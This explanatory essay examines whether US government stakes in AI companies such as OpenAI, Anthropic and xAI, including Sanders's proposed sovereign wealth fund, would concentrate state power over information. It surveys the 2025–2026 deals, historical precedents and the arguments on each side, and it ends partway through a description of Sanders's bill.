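# Whether government ties to AI companies could concentrate power over information and decision-making

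## How governments and AI companies are tied together

Governments own shares in AI companies, buy their products, give them legal orders and test their models before release. A state tie is any lasting financial or operational link of this kind. Public ownership of part of the leading AI developers would be a large new tie, and whether the United States should adopt it became an open dispute in the first week of June 2026.

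On June 2 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill that would move half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund (Fortune, 2026). Three days later President Donald Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI. Trump spoke of "a partnership in this revolution", which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, read as essentially endorsing Sanders's logic. That same Friday David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the idea. He wrote that nationalisation, or state takeover of private companies, would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a central government AI would have "totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

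Sanders, a socialist senator, and a Republican president wanted something similar, and the loudest objection came from the president's own side. Sanders objects to a few private owners keeping the gains from AI and deciding how it develops, while Sacks objects to officials deciding what AI tells people. Which worry deserves more weight depends partly on what shareholders can do and what a government can already do to an AI company without owning any of it.

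### Four kinds of tie

One tie is government ownership, the subject of the June quarrel. The largest American example so far is the 9.9% stake that the federal government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel makes hardware that AI runs on but is not a leading developer of AI models.

Governments are customers of AI companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A customer has power over a seller because it can threaten to stop buying or buy elsewhere, so that power grows with the contract's share of the seller's income. A government can also use the contract to set conditions on what the product must do, though in principle those conditions apply only to the version it buys.

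A government can restrict an AI company's models by legal order, without owning shares in the company or having a contract with it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls (legal limits on what may leave the country) on two Anthropic models, and both were out of service worldwide for most of the month. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes these as the first American export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware.

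Testing and information-sharing agreements let officials examine a model, often before its public release. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that American developers submit new models for government review voluntarily. In practice, the process may not be fully voluntary. In late June OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, not to release it without approval.

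A government can have several of these ties to one company, and each changes how the others work. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Patterson and Mallaby recount a New York Times story that Secretary Lutnick telephoned other technology leaders after the Intel deal, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to include Intel the next time they needed chips. A 9.9% shareholding doesn't give its owner the right to do that. Lutnick could make the calls because of his office, and the government's shares gave him a reason to.

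The government can also receive money from companies in which it has no stake. Nvidia and AMD, the two big American designers of AI chips, agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences. These payments work rather like a dividend for the Treasury.

The combination that affects AI developers most is a government owning shares in a company and having the power to hold back its products. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* points out that if the administration took OpenAI shares, it would have a financial interest in its own decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Economists and lawyers call it a regulatory conflict of interest when a government profits from the success of a company it regulates. The conflict could make officials too lenient towards the company the government part-owns, or too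 hard on its rivals.

### What a share gives its owner

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. If a company has issued 1,000 shares, a person who holds 50 of them owns 5% of it.

That 5% normally comes with two sets of rights. Cash rights entitle the owner to a share of dividends, which are the profits a company pays out to its owners, and to the proceeds from selling the stake. Control rights let the owner influence what the company does, through votes at shareholder meetings, seats on the board of directors or vetoes over particular decisions. In the simplest case, an owner of 5% gets 5% of the dividends and 5% of the votes. But a company can structure its shares to separate the two sets of rights almost entirely, and much of the dispute over public ownership is about whether it should.

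American deals already show that a government's financial stake in a company can be largely separate from its control over that company. Washington's Intel shares are worth a lot of money, but Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, describes the holding as passive, with no board seat and a promise to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In contrast, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the federal government kept a golden share, which is a share, often tiny in value, that carries a veto or some other special power. According to the *Government Ownership Dashboard*, a list of federal holdings kept by the libertarian Cato Institute, this share lets Washington veto certain business decisions but carries no conventional economic interest. Sanders's bill would give the public fund both a financial stake and control, through voting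 shares and board seats.

The administration has been much less specific. In June, Cato Institute (2026) found the details of Trump's plan unclear, beyond signs that officials wanted some kind of shares. A statement such as "the government should own 5% of OpenAI" gives the size of the financial claim but leaves open the main question of whether the government would get votes, board seats or vetoes.

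Some deals initially give the government a warrant or an option instead of shares. Either one is a right to buy shares later on agreed terms, and it carries no ownership or vote in the company until the government uses it. The distinction matters when counting federal holdings because trackers list warrants beside shares.

Cash rights may also bring in less than the headline values suggest, because a company that loses money has no profits to pay out as dividends, and an owner collects the sale price only by selling. Mallaby points out that the Intel stake has gained enormously on paper but that the government seems unlikely to sell it, so taxpayers may not see the gain. OpenAI, by Mallaby's account, is still losing money, so it has no profits from which to pay a dividend.

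Several of the proposals would put the public's shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests public assets for the long term, like those of Norway and Singapore. Altman's preferred model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. Patterson, who has worked with such funds for nearly thirty years, asks where the capital for an American fund would come from. Alaska and Norway used oil wealth, while Sanders and Altman would use shares taken or accepted from the AI companies themselves. The fund's value would therefore depend on one industry unless its managers later sold shares and invested the money in other industries. The law that sets up the fund would also decide who votes its shares.

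### China, the Gulf states and Europe

Other governments have arranged their ties differently. In China, state-backed investors have taken stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of internet companies. In 2021, one such investor bought a stake in a Chinese unit of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a large AI developer, and gained the right to name one of the unit's three directors. Chinese regulators also require companies to register AI chatbots before offering them to the public. The Gulf monarchies act mainly as large investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company co-founded by the state fund Mubadala, has bought shares in both OpenAI and xAI. Two of the firms in which Trump wants an American public stake therefore already have a foreign state among their shareholders. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI company, Humain. European governments rely more on regulation and public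 money. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, holds a minority stake in the French developer Mistral, and the European Union pays for supercomputers that AI firms can use. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of large models and fine them.

### The American portfolio

For most of the time since the Second World War, the US government helped favoured industries with grants, loans and tax breaks. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes the move to taking shares in companies during Trump's second term as a significant shift in industrial policy. No official ledger shows the total size of these holdings. Roytburg found them scattered across at least four agencies that report them differently, and the stakes in privately held companies do not appear in securities filings.

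In mid-2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, which has the most complete public count, listed 30 announced U.S. government investments worth $26.7 billion. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, by Hillman, gives the newest figure, $30.3 billion across 48 deals. The Commerce Department accounts for 29 of them, the Defense Department for 13, the government's development bank for six and the Energy Department for two. These add up to 50, presumably because some deals involve more than one agency. The 18 additional deals added only $3.6 billion, so the recent ones are mostly small. The Intel investment, at about $8.9 billion, makes up nearly 30 percent of the total.

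These sums are based on announcements, and some of the announced deals are far from finished purchases. Roytburg describes nine quantum-computing deals, which Commerce announced in a single week, as closer to outline terms than to signed contracts. Counts also vary with what is included. The Cato Institute counts companies instead of deals and leaves out the development bank's investments, reasoning that Congress expressly authorised them. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals in late October, according to *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

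The $30.3 billion is the value of the deals as announced, which is quite different from the holdings' current value. The Intel stake alone was worth as much as $61 billion at one point in 2026, and although it had dropped to about $41 billion by late October, it was still worth more than the announced cost of the entire portfolio.

Most of the money has gone into things the United States fears running short of. Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* found that chips and critical minerals made up more than 80% of the value of the first 37 deals. Nine of the first sixteen deals involved minerals companies, which the Council on Foreign Relations links to China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, in April and October 2025. Some deals are more unusual, such as a 35% stake in a company competing for oil business in Venezuela.

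Of the four agencies, only the development bank has clear authority from Congress to own shares, under a 2018 law written with projects in developing countries in mind. A lawsuit challenges the Intel stake on the grounds that a federal agency needs Congress's permission to become part-owner of a publicly traded company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, would create a legal framework for the existing stakes.

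The US government has held larger stakes in companies than it does now. After the 2008 financial crash, it owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors. But Congress had approved the rescue programme and given it a special inspector general, and the government sold its stakes in both companies within about five years. Its current holdings have no comparable overseer and no planned sale date.

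### Why AI developers differ from the companies already in it

The US government's stated reasons for buying stakes in chip and mineral companies mostly don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials wanted Intel to survive because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan. They backed the rare-earth miner MP Materials because China dominates the supply and American mines struggle to compete on cost. There is no similar shortage of AI models, since there are several leading developers and most are American. Mallaby doubts that it would matter much if OpenAI disappeared.

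It is not clear that these companies need rescuing, and the two podcast hosts disagree about it. Patterson thinks they have plenty of access to capital. Mallaby thinks OpenAI's finances are weak and that Altman wants the government as a shareholder so that investors will expect government contracts to follow. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. Altman's explanation is that the public should share in the gains from AI. These explanations could all be true, and the known terms of the offer don't show which ones are.

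The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the stakes, says they would break with precedent in another way, because Washington would for the first time be taking direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms. Earlier deals were mainly with struggling or small companies. The think tank worries that a government that owns part of the leading firms has reason to protect them from new competitors.

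At the $852 billion valuation of its March funding round, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion, about as much as the Intel stake. Sanders's office valued its proposed fund at $7 trillion, about 230 times the cost of everything now in the portfolio.

For power over information, though, the largest difference is what the companies sell. An official with influence over a rare-earth miner can affect the supply of magnets. AI developers sell systems that answer questions, summarise the news and, increasingly, carry out tasks and help other organisations make decisions. Influence over a developer could in principle affect what its users read. The Intel and MP Materials deals cannot show whether that would happen, because neither company makes such systems.

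### The stake proposals and where they stand

The idea of a public stake in AI developers is older than the June quarrel, and it came first from the industry.

- Early 2025: Altman first pitches a government stake to the Trump administration, as CNBC later reported.
- August 2025: The government takes its Intel stake. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, calls it "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".
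- April 2026: OpenAI publishes a policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund, which would hold AI-related assets and pass the returns to citizens.
- June 2 to 5, 2026: Sanders announces the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Trump floats federal stakes, and Sacks objects.
- June 18, 2026: The text of Sanders's bill comes out, as reported in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).
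- June 22, 2026: Trump is still exploring the idea, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*.
- July 2, 2026: News breaks that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, in talks that The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes as early. Reuters reports that Anthropic and the White House have had no such discussion.
- September 23, 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar present a separate bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development.
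- October 26, 2026: Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public sets out who will control the company.

As of early December 2026, no leading American AI developer has announced a transfer of shares to the federal government, and Congress has passed no law requiring or accepting one. There is also no known committee vote on Sanders's bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the September bill to ban superintelligence unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. A compulsory transfer of half the industry's stock seems unlikely to pass more easily.

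A voluntary deal would also face obstacles. The administration paid for its Intel shares with grant money that Congress had set aside for chipmakers under the CHIPS Act of 2022. It has no similar money for AI developers, and both Axios and the Financial Times reported that an OpenAI deal might well need an act of Congress. Altman also wants every leading American developer to contribute the same share of its stock. When the plan became public in July, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

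By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for an initial public offering, their first sale of shares on the stock market. Tom's Hardware observed that a government stake agreed beforehand would fix Washington's position before the new shareholders arrived. Anthropic's filing has since become public, and Fortune described its terms in October in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board. The seven founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Under these terms, a public fund that bought Anthropic's ordinary shares would receive its portion of the money but have almost no say in the company, however many shares it bought.

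## The case that state ties would centralise information and decisions

David Sacks warned against government ownership of AI companies in a post on X on June 5, 2026, reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). He told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency that they should fear a government AI more. "AI won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality," he wrote. He argued that such a system could rewrite history, enforce conformity of opinion, carry out mass surveillance of Americans, and make the benefits it controls depend on approved behaviour. He said officials could turn it against conservatives, with results much worse than the limits on social media posts during the Covid pandemic. He feared an American version of China's social credit system, under which the authorities reward or punish people for their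 conduct.

Sacks warned about power over both information and decisions. Whoever controls a chatbot's answers can influence what its users believe. Control of an AI system that approves benefits, loans or permits can also influence what people are able to do, whether or not they believe what it tells them. Sacks thought the danger would come as the government "assumes direct ownership and control", but he did not explain how owning shares would give it either power.

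Sacks wrote as a recent insider. He had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, when Reuters reported that his time as a temporary government employee had ended. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

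Sacks also has money in the industry. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that he and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI while he worked at the White House, under waivers from the conflict-of-interest rules. Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics, called them "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars, at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. An investor in hundreds of AI-related firms has an obvious reason to oppose the government owning shares in them. His financial interest doesn't settle whether the warning is right, and several other writers make the case in more detail than he did.

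### Telephones, airlines and broadcasting

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, published the fullest historical version three days later, in R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalisation. Altman's 5% and Sanders's 50% both count as soft. Some writers on AI policy use "soft nationalisation" more widely, for any gradual build-up of government influence over the leading developers. Thierer rejects both kinds because they start from the same premise, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that as the government takes stakes, officials gain more ways to pressure companies, and choices about a model's design and acceptable answers become political.

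One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airlines' routes and prices. In 1971, the economist Alfred Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under constant pressure to protect the companies it regulates. President Jimmy Carter later brought Kahn in to deal with the board. Kahn concluded that the airlines' influence was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to abolish it.

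Thierer's *Unnatural Monopoly* (1994) traced the Bell telephone monopoly to government policy. That history includes the wartime nationalisation of July 1918, when Congress and President Woodrow Wilson put the country's telephone and telegraph systems under the postmaster general, Albert Burleson. Broadband Breakfast, a telecommunications news site, notes that Burleson had wanted the telephone inside the Post Office well before the war. The government gave the systems back after a year, though Burleson's time in charge had pushed the industry back towards monopoly. The episode supports the claim that officials use an emergency to get something they already wanted, but it doesn't show that they keep it.

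Broadcasting is the closest precedent for what Sacks fears. An American station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and must serve the "public interest", a phrase vague enough for officials to read their own preferences into it. Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control* (2025) traces the use of that power from the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to air opposing views on controversial subjects, to the "raised eyebrow" of the Nixon years, when a hint of official displeasure could be enough to influence a station. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened broadcasting licences after the ABC talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel joked about the political reaction to the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Brookings' *The Trump FCC's Regulatory Guile* (2026) recounts that the commission later ordered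 early licence reviews for eight ABC-owned stations, citing their diversity policies, and that ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued on free-speech grounds. Thierer expects officials with similar influence over AI firms to use the same tactics on their models' output.

But the airlines and ABC were private companies, and officials had power over them there because those officials set prices or issued licences. R Street's follow-up essay, *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, is a better source of evidence about government shareholding. It argues that even a minority stake works as a means of control once officials have influence over business decisions.

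Its most useful case is Renault, the French carmaker, whose board wanted in 2015 to keep a rule of one vote per share. The French state, which owned 15% of the company, spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding temporarily to almost 20%. With those votes, and a recent law that doubled the votes of long-term shareholders, it defeated the board's resolution. A government that owns shares can also change the law on how many votes shares carry, which no private investor can do. Anyone who promises that a public stake would stay passive has to account for this power.

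The essay's other European cases are weaker evidence. It blames the German government's stake in Deutsche Telekom for the country's slow broadband, and it describes the French president and German chancellor bargaining over which country's Airbus workers would lose their jobs. Airbus still became a successful rival to Boeing, as the essay admits.

The Trump administration has used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This is the clearest recent American example of officials using a shareholder's power for a political purpose. The R Street essay also calls OpenAI's proposed 5% stake a "golden share", but the reported terms of that offer don't mention a veto, which is the power that let the administration block the plant's closure.

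All of these disputes concerned jobs, factories, networks or votes. The essay argues that AI is likely to bring worse because people use a model's answers to form beliefs and make decisions, so a government that pressures the company also influences what the public knows.

### A lever that the next president inherits

Sacks worried about what a hostile government would do to conservatives. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, raised the same worry for the left in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*. He considers the bill an unconstitutional taking of property. A power that Congress creates for an official it trusts will also pass to whoever wins the next election, and Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Trump, or someone like him, to control the AI industry.

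Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute thinks this has already begun. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), he points out that Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren tried in 2022 to make chipmakers give the government warrants, shares or senior debt in return for subsidies. Their amendment failed, but three years later a Republican administration took the Intel stake. DeHaven argues that Republicans conceded the principle by accepting that stake, and that the parties can now only fight over who uses the power and for what. *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes a similar point about speech, warning that stakes would give future administrations a new way to influence the tools through which people get information.

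Any influence the government gains over AI companies would pass to the next president, so critics can object to these ties without distrusting the officials now in office. But the same objection applies to the tax authorities and the army, which the next president also inherits. To single out AI, critics need a reason why elections would be a weaker safeguard here than elsewhere. The most likely reason is that a party with influence over what voters read could make itself harder to vote out.

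Jennifer Huddleston, also of Cato, and DeHaven (2026) suggest in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* that a president could press a company to serve political goals and call it looking after the public's investment. They also ask whether a stake might give the government a new way to get users' data. American agencies already buy from commercial data brokers information that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and people tell chatbots a great deal. However, ordinary shares don't entitle anyone to see customers' conversations, so the government would also need something like a compliant board or a quiet request that the company felt unable to refuse.

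### The argument in four steps

These writers emphasise different dangers, but their arguments fit together as a chain:

1. People and organisations come to rely on AI for information and decisions.
2. State ties give officials levers over AI companies.
3. Officials use those levers for political ends.
4. Competition, courts and elections fail to stop them.

All four conditions have to hold for anything like the outcome Sacks describes. A milder result, such as one popular model giving lenient answers about the government for a few years, would require much less.

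The critics and the government they criticise both expect people to rely on AI. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, predicts that AI will be critical to how Americans "consume information, and navigate their daily lives". But heavy use alone would not give anyone power over information or decisions. "Curating reality" also requires that most people don't check a chatbot's answers, because someone who compares them with a rival model and a newspaper is hard to mislead for long. Power over decisions requires that agencies, banks or employers act on a model's output without much review. None of this depends on a state tie, and it would give a private owner the same power, which is Sanders's complaint.

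Officials can already influence AI companies without owning shares. The July 2025 order, for example, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. Sacks designed the order with another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Sacks defended the contract terms as a standard of accuracy. The order covers only government purchases and advises restraint in regulating models on the private market.

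Government influence over a model affects the public only if it reaches the version the public uses. Supporters of the order seem to have hoped it would reach that version. A writer in City Journal, a conservative magazine, who had worked with Sacks on the problem, praised the order for giving developers powerful incentives to produce unbiased models. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, expected the same kind of influence and called it censorship. A later administration could keep the order and change what counts as neutral. Control rights would give officials more direct influence than a contract, because a director or veto-holder can act on the whole company. Cash rights alone would give officials no formal means of influence.

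The broadcasting cases and the Illinois steel plant are good evidence that some officials use such levers politically. Still, none of the critics' cases shows an American government using shares to change what a company told the public. Carr's threats over speech relied on licences, and the steel veto, which did come from a share, concerned a factory.

Owning shares clearly gives the government a financial motive that conflicts with its role as regulator. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, calls this conflict of interest "built-in" in Semafor's *Debatable*. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that if voters expect a yearly payment from the fund, a president will want the companies to do well before an election and may push them into risks that taxpayers later pay for. Cash rights are enough to create this temptation to raise profits,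 but a government that only wanted dividends would have little reason to slant a chatbot's answers, particularly if slanted answers drove customers away.

The last step is the hardest for the critics, because several of them describe the present AI market as very competitive. Somin lists Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity as rivals and says new firms enter regularly. In Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI* (2026), the columnist Mark Whittington goes further and says the free market assures honest AI, since customers won't use a system that isn't absolutely truthful. If that were so, users would simply leave a company that slanted its model for the government, and a stake in one developer would threaten information very little. (It is also an optimistic view of customers, who often can't tell when an answer is slanted.)

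The critics' argument therefore depends on government ownership damaging competition. The government could either hold shares in every leading developer, as Sanders's bill would arrange and as Altman's plan would if the other companies joined, or favour the companies it owned until the others fell behind. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, expect favouritism. They note that after the bailouts of 2008 and 2009, politicians lobbied General Motors and Chrysler over which dealerships and plants to close, and they predict that AI start-ups would have to hire lobbyists and cultivate officials. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation and fears a government-backed oligopoly as well as a monopoly, because either would put control over knowledge in few hands.

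Courts have a mixed record of checking government power over companies. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime takeover of the telephones, but in 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction against the government in its dispute with Anthropic (Huddleston 2026, *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*). The case against government shareholdings is stronger than the case against government orders, because a company can challenge an official act such as an export control or a licence review. When a director votes a certain way, or a large shareholder telephones the chief executive, there may be nothing to take to court, and the company may not want to sue its own owner.

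### What the critics would still allow

The critics want different things in place of a public stake. Thierer accepts "broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations". Somin would restrict dangerous uses of AI, especially in war and government surveillance. Huddleston and DeHaven prefer voluntary safety frameworks, and Huddleston also wants Congress to restrain the government's own conduct by closing the data-broker loophole and requiring warrants for some uses of the technology. Sacks appears the most wary of regulation. In a passage that R Street quotes, he urged conservatives to think harder about the rules they were considering too.

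Thierer seems to object to officials' discretion over particular companies. That would reconcile his position with the history he tells, much of which is about the harm that regulators did. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airline could fly which route, and the FCC can threaten one network and leave another alone. A tax at the same rate for every firm gives an official much less to bargain with.

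A defender of the public stake can challenge that distinction by arguing that the critics' four steps would also count against the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers, which most of the critics accept. In a defence contract, officials choose the supplier and gain leverage over it, and the work involves surveillance and weapons more directly than a shareholding does. If contracts are tolerable because the law limits them, the law could limit a public stake as well.

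The critics responded in early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) said that ending the contract would have been disappointing but within bounds. It said the Pentagon went beyond normal villainy by threatening to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for firms that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. The Defense Department did apply the label. R Street's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* agreed that the government could have declined to renew the contract. It noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, which turned a dispute with one customer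 into something like a commercial blacklist.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the opposite charge of inconsistency, saying that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has called for more government oversight for years, replied that wanting oversight doesn't commit anyone to supporting the Pentagon's attempt to destroy a company. Critics of ownership can similarly argue that accepting the government's right to buy AI doesn't oblige them to accept that it may punish a seller who refuses its terms.

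Critics also need the point about financial interest to distinguish owning from buying, because their answer so far only distinguishes buying from coercion. A customer gains when a new rival offers something better or cheaper, whereas a shareholder in the old supplier loses. A government that only buys AI therefore has some reason to keep the market open to new companies, while one that owns part of OpenAI has a reason to keep them out, even if its shares carry no votes.

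The Anthropic dispute still weakens the claim that shares are the main danger, because officials acted against the company without owning any. In their July article, Huddleston and DeHaven ask Congress to reject ownership stakes and also to limit how agencies use procurement, export controls and informal pressure to favour particular companies. If Congress only rejected ownership stakes, officials would keep all the powers they used against Anthropic.

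## The case for a controlling public stake

Supporters of a controlling stake start from the power that private owners of AI already have. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which the New York Times ran in early June, Sanders objected that a handful of billionaires were deciding the future of humanity with almost no democratic input.

Sanders argues that the public helped to create AI and should share in the wealth it produces. He also argues that AI will change everyone's life, so everyone should have a say in how companies develop it. Giving the public half of each company's stock, with voting rights, would satisfy both claims, but an argument for sharing the wealth isn't automatically an argument for sharing control, or vice versa.

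### AI as shared knowledge

AI models learned from the books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific research and conversations of many generations, which Sanders calls "our collective intelligence." Companies mostly used this material without permission or payment, and Sanders says they have essentially stolen it. The article compares this accumulated knowledge to the oil that pays for public funds in Norway and Alaska, and says the knowledge is far more valuable.

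The comparison with oil holds only in part, because a company that trains a model on a library, unlike one that pumps oil, doesn't leave less for everyone else.

Ilya Somin, the libertarian law professor who warned the left about handing this power to Trump, replies in The Volokh Conspiracy that almost every product depends on knowledge built up by others. He says the same reasoning could justify confiscating houses, phones and refrigerators. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* adds that Sanders treats raw data as the source of AI's value and discounts the technical judgement that makes data useful. This objection has some merit, since many companies could have collected the same web pages but only a few have built leading models.

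The idea for the bill came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, who argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that without the public's data "the models are worthless". That is probably true, but the models would also be worthless without engineers or chips. Showing that an ingredient is necessary doesn't establish what share of the proceeds its suppliers should get, and the shared-knowledge argument doesn't justify 50% in particular.

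The argument is stronger on consent, because AI companies, unlike refrigerator makers, copied millions of copyrighted works without asking. Somin argues that the remedy for illegal copying is a lawsuit, since giving stock to the government would do nothing for the writers and artists whose work the companies used. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose law-journal article *Sharing the Algorithm* is behind the bill, expect licensing schemes to pay creators very little. They also argue that the companies harmed society as a whole by taking conversations, faces and voices. They point to the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which settled a class action in 2025 by giving the people it had injured a 23% stake. The settlement is a precedent for paying in shares, although Clearview agreed to it and the stake went to the injured people rather than to the government.

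The professors also want the stake to compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI. The Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* objects that the same reasoning would justify Congress taking half of the electric-car industry to compensate petrol-station attendants. Supporters would probably reply that they expect AI to displace workers in many industries at once, which would reduce wage-tax revenue just as more people needed help. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that AI executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. It also says the case for going beyond Sanders's 50% is stronger than most people realise.

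All of these are mainly arguments about money. An author who is owed royalties is entitled to payment, but not to run the publishing house. Sanders also speaks of benefiting "humanity", but the fund would pay only people in the United States, even though the models were trained on writing from around the world. The case for public control has to rest on who makes the decisions now.

### Who controls the companies now

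Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026) write in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, "Voters do not get to elect OpenAI's board." Wilkins is president of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and Tucker is a political scientist there. They point out that voters also have no say in whether a model puts keeping users engaged ahead of accuracy, or whether a new data centre runs on gas or wind.

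The leading companies' own rules give outsiders little power, even outsiders who buy shares:

- **Anthropic:** A trust and the seven founders keep control, whoever buys the ordinary shares.
- **OpenAI:** The company reorganised in October 2025 so that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business in which investors hold shares.
- **Meta:** Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, although other investors own most of the company.

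Sanders's picture of billionaires in charge fits Meta best. Anthropic and OpenAI gave some power to people who are supposed to look after a public mission and are not simply the largest owners, but the public can't vote those people out either. A sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the eight richest Americans, all of whom it describes as AI oligarchs, have more than $2.9 trillion between them, more than the bottom 59% of households combined.

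Somin responds that competition disciplines these owners. Wilkins and Tucker reply that markets add up the preferences of customers, whereas a public stake could add up those of citizens. The two groups overlap but want different things. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another, but that option doesn't help someone who loses a job to AI or lives beside a gas-powered data centre.

Supporters need to explain what a board seat would add, since citizens can already elect legislators who pass laws. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that owners see a company's information directly and can act before harm occurs, while regulators tend to react afterwards. Wilkins and Tucker emphasise that ownership lets the government act quickly. They say that officials under President Biden took two years to commit the money in a clean-energy fund, and Trump then cancelled the programme before the recipients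 received the money. The Trump administration intervened at US Steel's Illinois plant within months of getting its golden share. The R Street Institute sees that intervention as political interference, while Wilkins and Tucker count it as a success, partly because the plant employs union members.

Non-shareholders can also step in before a decision takes effect, though, as the delay of GPT-5.6 showed. Public directors would add considerable influence, at an earlier stage and over more subjects, including which models to train, what to reward them for, whom to employ as chief executive and what models tell their users.

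### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time excise tax that a company must pay in newly issued stock, enough to give the Treasury 50% of all its shares. If the company later issued more shares, for example to pay employees, it would owe the fund an equal number. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

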